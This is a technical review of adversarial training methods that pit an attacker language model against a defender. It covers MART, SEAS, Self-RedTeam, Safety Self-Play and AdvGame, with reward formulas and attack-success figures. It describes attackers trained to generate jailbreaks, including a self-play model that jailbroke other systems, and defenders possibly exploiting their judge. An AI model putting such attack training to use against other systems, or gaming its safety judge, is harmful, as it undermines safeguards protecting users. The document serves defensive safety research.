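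The share of unsafe answers on held-out prompts fell from 31.4% to 4.8%, according to the safety reward model. Human labellers found a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model had also selected the training data, so its scores probably overstate the improvement. MART remained a baseline for later work such as *MTSA* (2025), which deals with attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

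Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, kept old models as opponents. They had found that against a single fixed defender, 55% of the attacker's questions were about stealing and 23% were about killing. Each new attacker therefore trains against a mixture of all earlier defenders, and each new defender against a mixture of all earlier attackers. To set the proportions of each mixture, the researchers make a table of how every attacker does against every defender and solve it as a small game.

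The models had 3 billion parameters and talked for three turns per conversation. Ma and colleagues measure exploitability by what both the attacker and the defender could gain by switching to their best responses. Over 15 rounds, it fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 on the scale of the toxicity score. The success rate of human-written opening prompts fell from 52% to 1%, while the attacker's follow-ups still succeeded about 10% of the time. The equilibrium is hard to use in practice because it belongs to a population of defenders, so a developer would have to draw one at random for each conversation.

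*Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* alternates blocks of reinforcement learning, with 200 steps for the defender and then 400 for the attacker. On a sample of prompts that had broken earlier models, the attack success rate was 10.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Alternating training alone lowered it only to 9.3%, while adding a bonus for the attacker to vary its prompts lowered it to 4.5%.

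In SEAS, DPO on preference pairs lowered ASR more than imitating safe answers did. Diao and colleagues trained the same defender on the same data both ways, starting from an ASR of 62.2% on their own test prompts. After one round, ASR was 67.9% with imitation and 21.4% with DPO. After two rounds, it was 32.9% with imitation and 11.0% with DPO. The paper also lists MART as a competitor, with the same numbers as the imitation variant, so that comparison provides some evidence about the loss but very little about the rest of MART's method.

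### Adversarial Preference Learning: a reward without an outside judge

All of these methods need a classifier or reward model to say whether an attack worked. Adversarial Preference Learning does without one during training. Wang and colleagues start from a public dataset in which people have already compared two answers to each prompt, so every seed prompt $x$ comes with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The attacker rewrites the prompt as $x'$, and its reward depends on how likely each of those two existing answers becomes:

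$$R(x') = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{def}}(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{def}}(y_w \mid x')} - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x')}$$

The first term is large when the rewrite makes the defender favour the bad answer. The second term subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the same quantity for the reference model. Computing the score doesn't require generating or grading an answer, because it uses the defender's own probabilities.

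Invented log-probabilities for two rewrites show what $\alpha$ does:

| | Defender: bad answer, good answer | First term | Reference: bad answer, good answer | Second log-ratio | Reward at α = 0.2 | Reward at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite A | −35, −41 | 6 | −36, −40 | 4 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Rewrite B | −39, −40 | 1 | −43, −40 | −3 | 1.6 | 4 |

Rewrite A exposes the bigger weakness and scores higher at $\alpha = 0.2$. At $\alpha = 1$, rewrite B scores higher because the reward measures only how much worse the defender has become since training began, which is a poor guide to where it is weak. This reward is also useless in the first round, when the defender and the reference are the same model and every rewrite scores zero.

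Wang and colleagues tried six values of $\alpha$ and counted how often, on 60 prompts, GPT-4o judged the defender's answer more harmless than the original model's. The defender did best at 0.2, with 50 wins, and worst at 1. It won 43 times at both 0.1 and 0.4. A lead of seven wins on 60 prompts could easily be luck, and the headline win rate of 83% is the result at 0.2.

Each round covers 1,024 prompts. For each prompt, the highest- and lowest-scoring of the eight rewrites form the attacker's preference pair. The defender's pair consists of the two original answers attached to the highest-scoring rewrite, so it includes a safe answer even if the attack always succeeds. Each model then takes eight training steps.

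Two control runs suggest that a learning attacker matters. When the attacker never trained, the ASR on plain harmful requests was 31.3%, close to the 32.5% for DPO on fixed pairs and far above the full method's 11.3%. When a reward model scored the attacks instead, the ASR was 22.5%. The DPO baseline used a $\beta$ of 0.1, while the defender in the other runs used 0.01, so the DPO model was less free to move from its starting point. But the run with the untrained attacker also used 0.01, and it did hardly any better than DPO.

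Llama 3, which Meta had already trained for safety, had little room to improve. The ASR on plain requests fell from 7.5% to 6.3%, a difference of one request if the test set had 80, as the figures suggest. The version with an untrained attacker did just as well. The full method did clearly better only on attacks that show the attacking model earlier successes, where it reduced the ASR from 17.5% to 6.3%, compared with 13.8% for the version with an untrained attacker.

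The phrase "without an outside judge" needs qualification, because people judged the answers when they built the dataset, and the method cannot run on prompts that lack such a pair. The reward also depends on only the two answers in each pair, so a defender can learn to assign a low probability to one harmful answer and still write a different one. Nothing checks that the attacker's rewrites are faithful to the original message. The attacker is instructed to make the user's message more harmful, but the attached answers still belong to the original. If a rewrite changes the message enough, the "preferred" answer no longer answers it.

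### Lifelong Safety Alignment: restarting from the original defender

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran two long rounds instead of thirty short ones. Their first defender was RR, an open model that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. They used GPT-4o to extract initial strategies for the attacker from ten papers on jailbreaks. The attacker, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, then applied those strategies to a pool of 4,000 harmful requests.

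The attacker improves mainly by studying its failures. For each request the defender has resisted, the attacker reads its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, works out why the attempts failed, and proposes a new strategy and prompt. It makes eight proposals on the first pass and one on each later pass. The search stops after five passes or once the attacker has succeeded on 95% of the requests. The researchers fine-tune the attacker on its successes halfway through and at the end.

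To avoid forgetting, the researchers repair the model by fine-tuning the original defender, not the latest one, on the stored successful attacks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes a refusal for each attack, with an extra instruction placed before the attack to help it resist. The defender is trained to imitate these refusals, with no rejected answers.

The test used 100 new requests, and a request counted as broken if any of eight prompts succeeded:

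| | Attacker at the start of the round | Attacker after training | Same attacker after the defender's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 55% | 73% | 4% |
| Round 2 | 4% | 9% | 7% |

The second repair improved the result against the training attacker by only two requests out of 100, but it helped much more against an outside attack. Wang, Qin and colleagues also ran Simple Adaptive Attack, an existing method they had kept off the attacker's reading list. It succeeded 100% of the time against the original defender, 96% after the first round and 38% after the second.

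Some of that gain may not reflect greater safety, because the 100% comes from a rule-based judge. A language-model judge classified most of the same attacks on the original defender as failures. The later defenders may partly have learned to phrase refusals in a way that the rule detects.

The results depended heavily on the choice of attacker. The researchers first tried Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, which broke RR on only 8% of requests after a full round of training. A DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size reached 52%. A developer who had tried only the chat model would have concluded that RR was nearly safe and needed little repair.

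### What the developer has to choose

| | MART | SEAS | Adversarial Preference Learning | Lifelong Safety Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 3 | 30 | 2 |
| Defender that starts each round | the latest | the latest | the latest | the original |
| Defender retrains on old attacks? | no | no | no | yes |
| Source of the safe answer | the defender | the defender | a human-labelled dataset | another model |
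| General data mixed in for the defender | none | 7,000 pairs, then 14,000 per round | none | 20,000 conversations, plus XSTest |

The number of rounds isn't comparable across these methods, because a round of Adversarial Preference Learning is eight training steps, while a round of Lifelong Safety Alignment is an attack campaign followed by a new fine-tuning run.

It is still unclear whether each round should continue from the latest defender or restart from the original. Restarting keeps side effects from accumulating and puts old and new attacks in the same training set. Wang, Qin and colleagues restart to avoid forgetting, but they report no run that continued from the latest model, so the benefit is untested. The closest evidence favours continuing. Diao and colleagues trained their original defender in a single run on the data from all three rounds, which left an ASR of 26.8%, compared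 with 7.0% when they trained on the same data round by round.

The reference model may explain this. SEAS updates the reference each round, so the defender can drift further every time, whereas a single DPO run ties it to the original model throughout. Lifelong Safety Alignment uses imitation training, which has no such tie, so the result may not apply there. The result also comes from one run with unchanged settings, which may have suited the shorter rounds better.

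Mixing general data into safety training keeps the model useful. SEAS mixes 3.5 general pairs with each safety pair in the first round and seven in later rounds. Its defender's score on Arena-Hard rose from 4.6 to 13.3, but a control model trained only on the general data reached 13.4, so the safety pairs contributed nothing to the gain and did no visible harm. The control was no safer than before, so the drop in ASR came from the attacks. MART added no general data and relied on its helpfulness threshold, and its helpfulness scores fell by 3% to 4% between the first round and the last.

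Lifelong Safety Alignment left average general ability almost unchanged, with the mean across 11 tests going from 56.2% to 56.3%. But grade-school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 68.5% and instruction following from 60.1% to 54.1%, while one of the two coding tests rose from 28.7% to 42.7%. The researchers sensibly put XSTest into the training data to prevent over-refusal, but this means XSTest can't also be used to test for over-refusal, and they report no other measure of it.

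### What later rounds add

On a fixed set of prompts, the gains from each round shrink quickly. The four rounds of MART cut the share of unsafe answers by 16.0, 5.3, 4.3 and 1.1 percentage points. The three rounds of SEAS cut the ASR by 40.9, 10.4 and 4.0 points. Adversarial Preference Learning levelled off after about 25 of its 30 short rounds. The runs with fixed pairs or an untrained attacker peaked earlier, at around round 15.

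Ge and colleagues stopped after round four because too few attacks were succeeding to provide enough training data. The attacker's new prompts succeeded 29.7% of the time in round one, 31.9% in round two, 20.3% in round three and 10.2% in round four. The researchers suspected that further progress would need outside help, such as human attackers or other jailbreak methods.

SEAS gives the best view of what lies behind such a falling curve, because Diao and colleagues ran every attacker against every defender. The table gives the ASR, with version 0 as the starting model:

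| | Defender 0 | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 0 | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacker 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The rows show that the defence works, since every attacker does worse against defender 3 than against any earlier defender. The only increase within a row is attacker 3's, from 95.2% to 97.1%. There is no sign that defender 3 has lost its resistance to attackers 0 and 1.

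The results on the diagonal, where each attacker meets the defender of its own generation, are much less reassuring. After three rounds, attacker 3 had a 74% success rate against defender 3, higher than the rate at the start. On the fixed test prompts, defender 3 had an ASR of 7.0%, close to the 5.5% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had given extensive safety training. But attacker 3 succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct only 17.7% of the time. This comparison favours Llama-3-8B-Instruct because attacker 3 had never trained against it. Even so, the fixed test clearly missed most of defender 3's remaining weaknesses.

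It is harder to say how many different weaknesses lie behind the 74%. Prompts pooled from all four attackers resemble one another slightly more (a similarity score of 0.47) than the first attacker's own prompts do (0.42), which hints at some narrowing, although Diao and colleagues argue that their attackers stay diverse. Llama Guard 2 was also the judge in both training and this test, so some of the wins may come from exploiting the judge's errors.

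Lifelong Safety Alignment ended with the opposite result, an attacker that succeeded only 7% of the time. Yet the attacker's success rate against LAT, another hardened model that took no part in the training, rose from 39% to 57% after the first round and to 60% after the second. The defender had learned to resist this attacker in particular, and the 38% from Simple Adaptive Attack suggests that this resistance only partly transfers to other attacks.

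### For and against rounds

Training in rounds takes little compute because only one model has to be in training at any moment. A full run of Adversarial Preference Learning on Mistral-7B took about eight hours and needed as few as two data-centre GPUs. The attacks from each round are also saved to disk, so the developer can read them, remove unfaithful rewrites and false alarms, and check whether they are repetitive before training the defender on them. If a round goes wrong, the developer can go back to the previous model.

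Such a file also shows what a repair has fixed. Wang, Qin and colleagues sorted the successful attacks by type. Fiction and role-play formed the largest group in the first round, at about a quarter, but made up less than 5% in the second, when neutral technical wording and indirect or hypothetical questions were the most common.

The main drawback is that each side trains against an outdated opponent. In SEAS, defender 1 trained on attacker 0's prompts and cut that attacker's success rate to 16.4%, but attacker 1, which existed by then, succeeded 59.0% of the time. The attacker has the same problem. Attacker 1 succeeded in 88.2% of attempts against the frozen defender 0, but much of what it had learned stopped working once the defender changed. A defender that sees only the newest attacks may also lose its resistance to older ones, which can lead the two sides to repeat earlier attacks and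 defences, though three rounds of SEAS were too few to show this.

Shorter rounds reduce the lag. Adversarial Preference Learning uses eight steps per round, so neither the attacker nor the defender gets far ahead of the other. The shortest possible round updates both models at every step. However, shorter rounds leave no time for anyone to read the attacks before the defender trains on them.

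## One model that plays both attacker and defender

Self-RedTeam shortens each round to a single training step. One model writes the attack, answers it and learns from both, so the opponent is never more than a step out of date. Liu and colleagues use one model partly because a second would double the memory needed or force the developer to keep moving weights on and off the processors. They also argue that a model facing an opponent that shares its weights will find its own weaknesses, whereas training against an outside attacker might lead it to overfit to that attacker's patterns.

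### One training step

The two roles share every weight and differ only in their instructions. Each step goes as follows:

1. The developer freezes the current model for generating text and draws a batch of seed prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Half of each kind go straight to the defender and half go to the attacker, which produces the four equal groups of prompts.
2. Under the attacker's instructions, the model reasons privately about how to disguise the seed and then writes a new prompt. The defender receives only the prompt.
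3. Under the defender's instructions, the model reasons privately about what it has received and then writes an answer.
4. WildGuard labels the prompt and the answer without access to either side's private reasoning, and each role gets its reward.
5. The developer converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse than usual each output was.
6. The model's weights change to make outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Outputs from both roles go into the same updates.

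For role $P$ (attacker or defender) with total reward $R_P$, the advantage of the token at position $t$ is

$$A_{P,t} = R_P - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{P,i} \mid y_{P,<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{P,i} \mid y_{P,<i})}, \qquad A^{\mathrm{norm}}_{P,t} = \frac{A_{P,t} - \mathrm{mean}(A_P)}{\mathrm{std}(A_P)}$$

The sum is the KL penalty for the rest of the output, with $\beta = 0.01$. The mean and standard deviation cover only that role's outputs. Liu and colleagues call this separate normalisation critical for letting one model learn from opposite rewards, but none of their ablations removes it.

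A made-up batch shows why it could matter. Suppose that ten attacks meet the defender, nine draw a refusal and one draws a harmful answer. With both reward amounts set to 1, the winner of each exchange gets 2 and the loser gets −2. Ignoring the KL penalty, the advantages are:

| Output | Number | Reward | Advantage, roles pooled | Advantage, roles separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the defender | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
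| Harmful answer | 1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Failed attack | 9 | −2 | −1 | −0.33 |
| Successful attack | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Normalising advantages across both roles together makes nearly everything the model writes as an attacker less likely, including useful behaviour such as staying on topic. When each role is normalised separately, its advantages sum to zero, and most of the learning comes from the one unusual exchange.

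That emphasis magnifies the errors of an unreliable judge. If the one attack judged successful is a false alarm, the mistake carries nine times the weight of an ordinary failed attack. When only one attack in a hundred earns a reward, that attack's advantage rises to about 10.

### Protecting conversation quality

Training on the game alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation, so the recommended version adds 30,000 supervised examples. Half the prompts are harmless ones from WildJailbreak and half come from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of general requests. The starting model writes the answers. Then, in a fresh session, it takes each prompt and answer and writes reasoning that could have led to that answer. Classifiers remove harmful answers and wrongful refusals, which make up less than 3% of the total. Each training update uses the sum of the gradients from these examples and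 from the game.

A run takes two to four hours on four H200 data-centre processors. Liu and colleagues estimate that the game without supervised data takes 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone. Most of the added time comes from the extra text. For every 100 seeds, the defender writes 100 answers and the attacker writes 50 prompts, so the model trains on 150 outputs instead of 100.

With the supervised data included, self-play took about as long as defender-only training on Llama 3.1 (3 hours 32 minutes versus 3 hours 35 minutes), but it still took 15% longer on Qwen2.5-7B.

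### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained four models that already had safety training, along with an "abliterated" Llama 3.1, a version with its refusal behaviour removed. Each cell below gives the figure before and after training with the recommended version:

| Model | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, HarmBench jailbreaks | Compliance, suspicious-looking harmless prompts | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
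|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 26.5% → 17.8% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 13.1% → 6.4% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 25.9% → 14.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.1% → 24.0% | 65.4% → 22.1% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

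The harmless prompts come from WildJailbreak. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare each answer with one from a strong reference model, and corrects for length.

Every model became much harder to jailbreak, but WildJailbreak prompts still succeeded between a fifth and half of the time. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 95%" comes from plain harmful requests, where Llama 3.1's attack success rate was already low and fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The abliterated model's result varied a good deal across eight checkpoints, with an attack success rate of 24.0% ± 8.1 points.

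Safety training barely changed general knowledge. No safety-trained model's score moved by more than half a point on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Instruction following declined more. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 80.4% to 74.3% on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers obey instructions about format, length and wording.

### Which ingredients matter

The ablations on Qwen2.5-14B separate the effect of the attacker from those of the private reasoning and the supervised data:

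| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, HarmBench jailbreaks | Compliance, suspicious-looking harmless prompts | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Defender only, with supervised data | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play, with supervised data (recommended) | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
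| Self-play, no private reasoning | 30.8% | 3.1% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

Self-play beats defender-only training by a wide margin on WildJailbreak, with or without the supervised data. Part of that margin may come from a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues describe the defender-only runs as training on static attacks, but according to their appendix, all 26,000 prompts are plain requests and are rewritten only in runs with an active attacker. If so, the defender-only model never trained on a disguised request. Training it on WildJailbreak's ready-made jailbreaks would have been a tougher test of whether the attacker needs to learn.

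The supervised data restores conversation quality but lowers safety on WildJailbreak by ten points. It also shrinks self-play's advantage over defender-only training, and that advantage mostly disappears on two models. Across nine measures of safety on harmful prompts, the recommended version beats its defender-only counterpart on eight for Qwen2.5-3B and seven for Qwen2.5-14B, but on only three for Qwen2.5-7B and two for the standard Llama 3.1. Most of the losses are small. On all five models, self-play still does better on WildJailbreak and on the adversarial half of WildGuardTest, a related benchmark. Without supervised data, self-play did better on all nine measures for Qwen2.5-7B and eight for Llama. The supervised data may shrink the advantage because the starting model wrote its answers, which would pull the defender back towards where it began.

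The last row of the table weakens the case for the recommended version. Self-play without private reasoning did better on seven of the nine safety measures, tied on one, and kept nearly the same AlpacaEval win rate without any supervised data. Its IFEval score, 79.9%, was also almost unchanged from the start. The loss of conversation quality therefore seems to come mainly from training the model to use the private-reasoning format, and much less from the game itself. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same pattern, with its AlpacaEval win rate falling from 33.4% to 20.7% with private reasoning but only to 31.7% without it.

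Liu and colleagues keep the private reasoning because Llama 3.1 answered far fewer harmless prompts without it. Of WildJailbreak's suspicious-looking harmless prompts, the standard model answered only 52.8% and the abliterated version 47.0%. They compare these figures with 93.6% and 80.6% for the recommended version, which also has the supervised data. Adding only the reasoning to self-play still raised the figures to 85.2% and 91.8%. They also found that attacks were less varied without the reasoning.

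Without reasoning, the standard Llama model still answered 98.5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are short and direct, so its refusals were not indiscriminate. It appears to have learned to refuse anything that looked like an elaborate jailbreak, which also explains its very low ASR of 2.4% on WildJailbreak. For the two larger Qwen models, though, the evidence favours leaving the reasoning out, even though this lowered compliance with suspicious-looking harmless prompts by two to three points. On Qwen2.5-3B, compliance fell by about seven points, which makes the choice less clear.

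### Safety Self-Play: returning to past failures

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, describe Safety Self-Play, which also uses one model for both roles. To guard against forgetting earlier attacks, it stores failures and returns to them later. Its seeds are 5,000 harmful goals. A judge model scores each answer from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance. The rewards are

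$$r_{\mathrm{att}} = \frac{\mathrm{score} - 1}{4}, \qquad r_{\mathrm{def}} = \frac{5 - \mathrm{score}}{4}$$

and always add up to 1, so one role gains exactly what the other loses.

There are two pools of failures. When the attacker's reward is below 0.5, its goal goes into the attack pool so that the attacker can try again. When the defender's reward is below 0.5, the attack prompt goes into the defence pool. The model then replays the items with the highest priority:

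$$\mathrm{priority}_i = (1 - \bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the item's most recent reward, $n_i$ is the number of times the model has replayed it, $N$ is the number of items in the pool, and $c = \sqrt{2}$. The first term favours bad failures, and the second favours items the model has rarely replayed. This is an upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard way of dividing effort between known problems and little-tested ones.

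Each pool levels off at about 80 items. At that size, three attack prompts would rank like this:

| Latest answer to the attack | Earlier replays | First term | Second term | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 5, full compliance | 0 | 1.00 | 2.96 | 3.96 |
| Score 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.96 | 3.71 |
| Score 5, full compliance | 3 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 2.48 |

The second term dominates because items in the pool differ by at most 0.25 in the first term, while the first replay alone lowers the second by 0.87. The rule therefore favours the items that the model has replayed least and uses severity mainly to break ties. Severity can outweigh a difference of one replay only after the model has replayed both items at least twice.

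After each replay, the new reward overwrites the old one, and the item leaves the pool if the new reward is at least 0.5. An answer with a score of 3 gives both roles exactly 0.5, so it enters neither pool, and a stored attack counts as solved if the new answer scores 3. In their tests, however, Wang and colleagues count any score of 3 or more as a successful attack, so answers that score exactly 3 are failures in the evaluation but are not stored for replay.

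The measured gains are large. The table averages the ASR over six attack methods, including optimised suffixes, role-play, and attacks that another language model refines step by step:

| Model | Untrained | Safety Self-Play | Without replay | Replay in random order | Two separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
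| Vicuna-7B | 81.3% | 5.7% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 11.3% |
| Mistral3-8B | 74.9% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 8.0% |

MART, the four-round method, averaged 12.9% on Qwen2.5-7B in the same tests. Training without replay achieves most of the improvement over the untrained models. Adding replay then removes between about a fifth and three-fifths of the attacks that still succeed. On Mistral3-8B, the priority rule was hardly better than random choice.

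The tests use the same kind of judge and the same scoring scale as the training reward, so they can't show whether the model has learned to exploit the judge. Vicuna's ASR for one of the six attacks is also inconsistent, at 5.1% in the main results but 10.1% in the ablation for the same full method. The higher figure would raise Vicuna's average to 6.5%.

Wang and colleagues also present reward curves as evidence for replay, interpreting them as a sign that both roles improve. The two roles' rewards mirror each other and swing around 0.5 without the pools, but both trend upwards with them. However, the two rewards from any one exchange add up to 1, so both averages can rise only if they cover different exchanges, such as goals from one pool and attack prompts from the other. The curves show that the model gets better at the items it replays, but they are weak evidence that it gets better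 overall.

Safety Self-Play also reduces general ability more than Self-RedTeam does. Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, and Llama 3's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 84.5% to 75.3%. A KL penalty or general training data might have limited these drops, but the published objective doesn't include the former and the method doesn't add the latter.

Without harmless seeds, the reward also gives the defender no reason to answer anything. The trained models refused 24% to 25% of safe prompts on OR-Bench, a lower rate than with the four other defences in that comparison. The untrained models' rates are missing, so we can't tell how much of this over-refusal came from the training.

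### The dispute over shared weights

Paulus and colleagues reject the single-model design. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also warn that gradients from training one role can affect the other, and that the attacker may start refusing to attack.

If "unsafe" means easy to jailbreak, the results contradict the first claim. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B through self-play and then used it to attack other systems. Its jailbreaks worked on 59.0% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and on 52.5% against Llama 3. Jailbreak-R1, a dedicated attack model, succeeded about as often. But the same training had reduced the average attack success rate against Qwen itself to 2.0%.

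The claim holds better in another sense, because anyone who has the attacker's instructions can ask the deployed model to write jailbreaks for other systems. An ASR measured on ordinary harmful requests does not measure this ability. Liu and colleagues accept that their models need extra safeguards for this reason, and suggest a system prompt that tells the model to refuse requests resembling the attacker's instructions, a classifier that watches inputs and outputs, and terms of use that people must accept before downloading the weights. Sharing weights trains the ability further, so using separate models would reduce the problem, but it would not remove it. Paulus and colleagues start both their Qwen attacker and their defender from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, so the defender begins with some of this ability too.

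How often the attacker refuses depends on the starting model. Liu and colleagues sampled between 3,000 and 5,000 attack attempts per model from the second half of training. The attacker refused 25.3% of the time on Llama 3.1 and 7.2% on the abliterated version, but no more than 0.11% on any Qwen model. Each refusal wastes a seed, because the defender gets no attack to train on. Paulus and colleagues had the same problem with separate models and solved it by using an abliterated Llama as the attacker and the standard one as the defender, which a developer with a single model can't do.

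It is harder to tell whether gradients leaking between the roles make the defender less safe, because comparisons of the finished defenders conflict. On WildJailbreak, the ASR of AdvGame's GRPO version was 19 points lower than Self-RedTeam's, but the payoffs and the judge also differed. The supervised data alone could account for a gap nearly that large, since removing it in Liu and colleagues' own tests lowered the ASR of the same 7-billion-parameter model from 48.9% to 31.8%.

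Safety Self-Play's ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of sharing, and it favours using one model for both roles. Splitting the roles raised the attack success rate for all six attacks on all four models, by 2.4 to 7.1 points. But Wang and colleagues do not describe retuning the settings after the split, and settings that suit one shared model may not suit two separate ones. Neither result justifies a general rule against sharing weights.

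Adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model, offer a compromise. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Self-RedTeam, trains separate adapters for the attacker and defender on one frozen model, so most of the memory saving remains. On three open models, attackers became better at drawing out harmful answers over several turns and defenders became better at resisting, including on goals absent from training. Because the attack training stays in the attacker's adapter, the developer can release the model without it.

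## Two separate models trained together

AdvGame gives the attacker and the defender their own weights and updates both at every step. The defender never practises writing attacks, which removes the main objection to self-play, but training takes much more computing power. Paulus and colleagues ran each experiment on 16 H200 processors, half generating text and half training, for at most 48 hours or 1,000 steps. Each experiment therefore used up to 768 processor-hours, compared with 8 to 16 for a Self-RedTeam run.

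### Deriving the two losses

Each example starts with a seed prompt $s$ and its label $c$, harmful or benign. The attacker $\rho$ rewrites the seed as $x$, and the defender $\pi$ answers with $y$. Each model maximises its own reward, less a KL penalty for moving away from its reference model:

$$\max_\rho\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\mathrm{att}}(c,s,x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\mathrm{def}}(c,s,x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

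The defender's half is the problem that DPO already solves. For a given rewrite, the best defender is

$$\pi^*(y \mid c,s,x) = \frac{1}{Z(c,s,x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R_{\mathrm{def}}(c,s,x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z$ cancels between two replies to the same rewrite, as it did in the original derivation, which leaves the defender's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{def}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

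This is the ordinary DPO loss on different data. The attacker writes new prompts at every step, so the defender no longer trains on a fixed list. The ideal defender depends on the seed and its label as well as the rewrite, but the real one receives only the rewrite and must infer from it whether the request is harmful. If a harmful seed and a benign seed led to the same rewrite, the judge would rank deflection higher for the harmful seed and compliance higher for the benign one, and the two updates would conflict.

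The attacker's half needs an extra step, because its reward depends on a reply that the defender samples after the rewrite is finished. A rewrite is therefore worth its average reward over the replies it might draw:

$$\rho^*(x \mid c,s) = \frac{1}{Z(c,s)}\,\rho_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c,s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[R_{\mathrm{att}}(c,s,x,y)\big]\Big)$$

Subtracting the equations for two rewrites removes $Z$ as before, but what remains is an average:

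$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\big[R_{\mathrm{att}}(c,s,x_1,y_1) - R_{\mathrm{att}}(c,s,x_2,y_2)\big] = \beta\log\frac{\rho^*(x_1 \mid c,s)}{\rho_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1 \mid c,s)} - \beta\log\frac{\rho^*(x_2 \mid c,s)}{\rho_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2 \mid c,s)}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap for any one pair of replies is the log-odds that the judge prefers the first rewrite. The left side is thus an average of log-odds, and applying $\sigma$ to an average doesn't give the average probability. Paulus and colleagues get around this by defining the preference between two rewrites in log-odds from the start:

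$$\bar P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \sigma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\big[\sigma^{-1}\big(P((x_1,y_1)\succ(x_2,y_2))\big)\big]\Big)$$

The attacker's loss then has the same form as the defender's, with rewrites in place of replies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{att}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\phi(x_w \mid c,s)}{\rho_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w \mid c,s)} - \beta\log\frac{\rho_\phi(x_l \mid c,s)}{\rho_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l \mid c,s)}\right)$$

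Training only approximates the derivation. It uses the current defender in place of the ideal one, and it learns from yes-or-no verdicts on sampled replies, which estimate the average probability instead of the average log-odds. Training therefore gives less weight than the derivation does to an attack that usually fails but sometimes succeeds completely. Suppose rewrite 1 loses narrowly to rewrite 2 on nine pairs of replies out of ten, with log-odds of −1, and wins overwhelmingly on the tenth, with log-odds of 9. The average log-odds are 0, so the derivation rates the two rewrites equally, but rewrite 1's average probability of winning is only 34%, so training would favour rewrite 2.

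### One iteration

The developer draws a batch of labelled seeds, and each seed goes through these steps:

1. The attacker writes two rewrites.
2. The judge checks whether each rewrite is faithful to the seed.
3. The defender answers each faithful rewrite twice, without access to the seed or the label.
4. The judge picks the better reply to each rewrite, which gives up to two preference pairs for the defender.
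5. The judge compares the two rewrites by their better replies, which gives one preference pair for the attacker.
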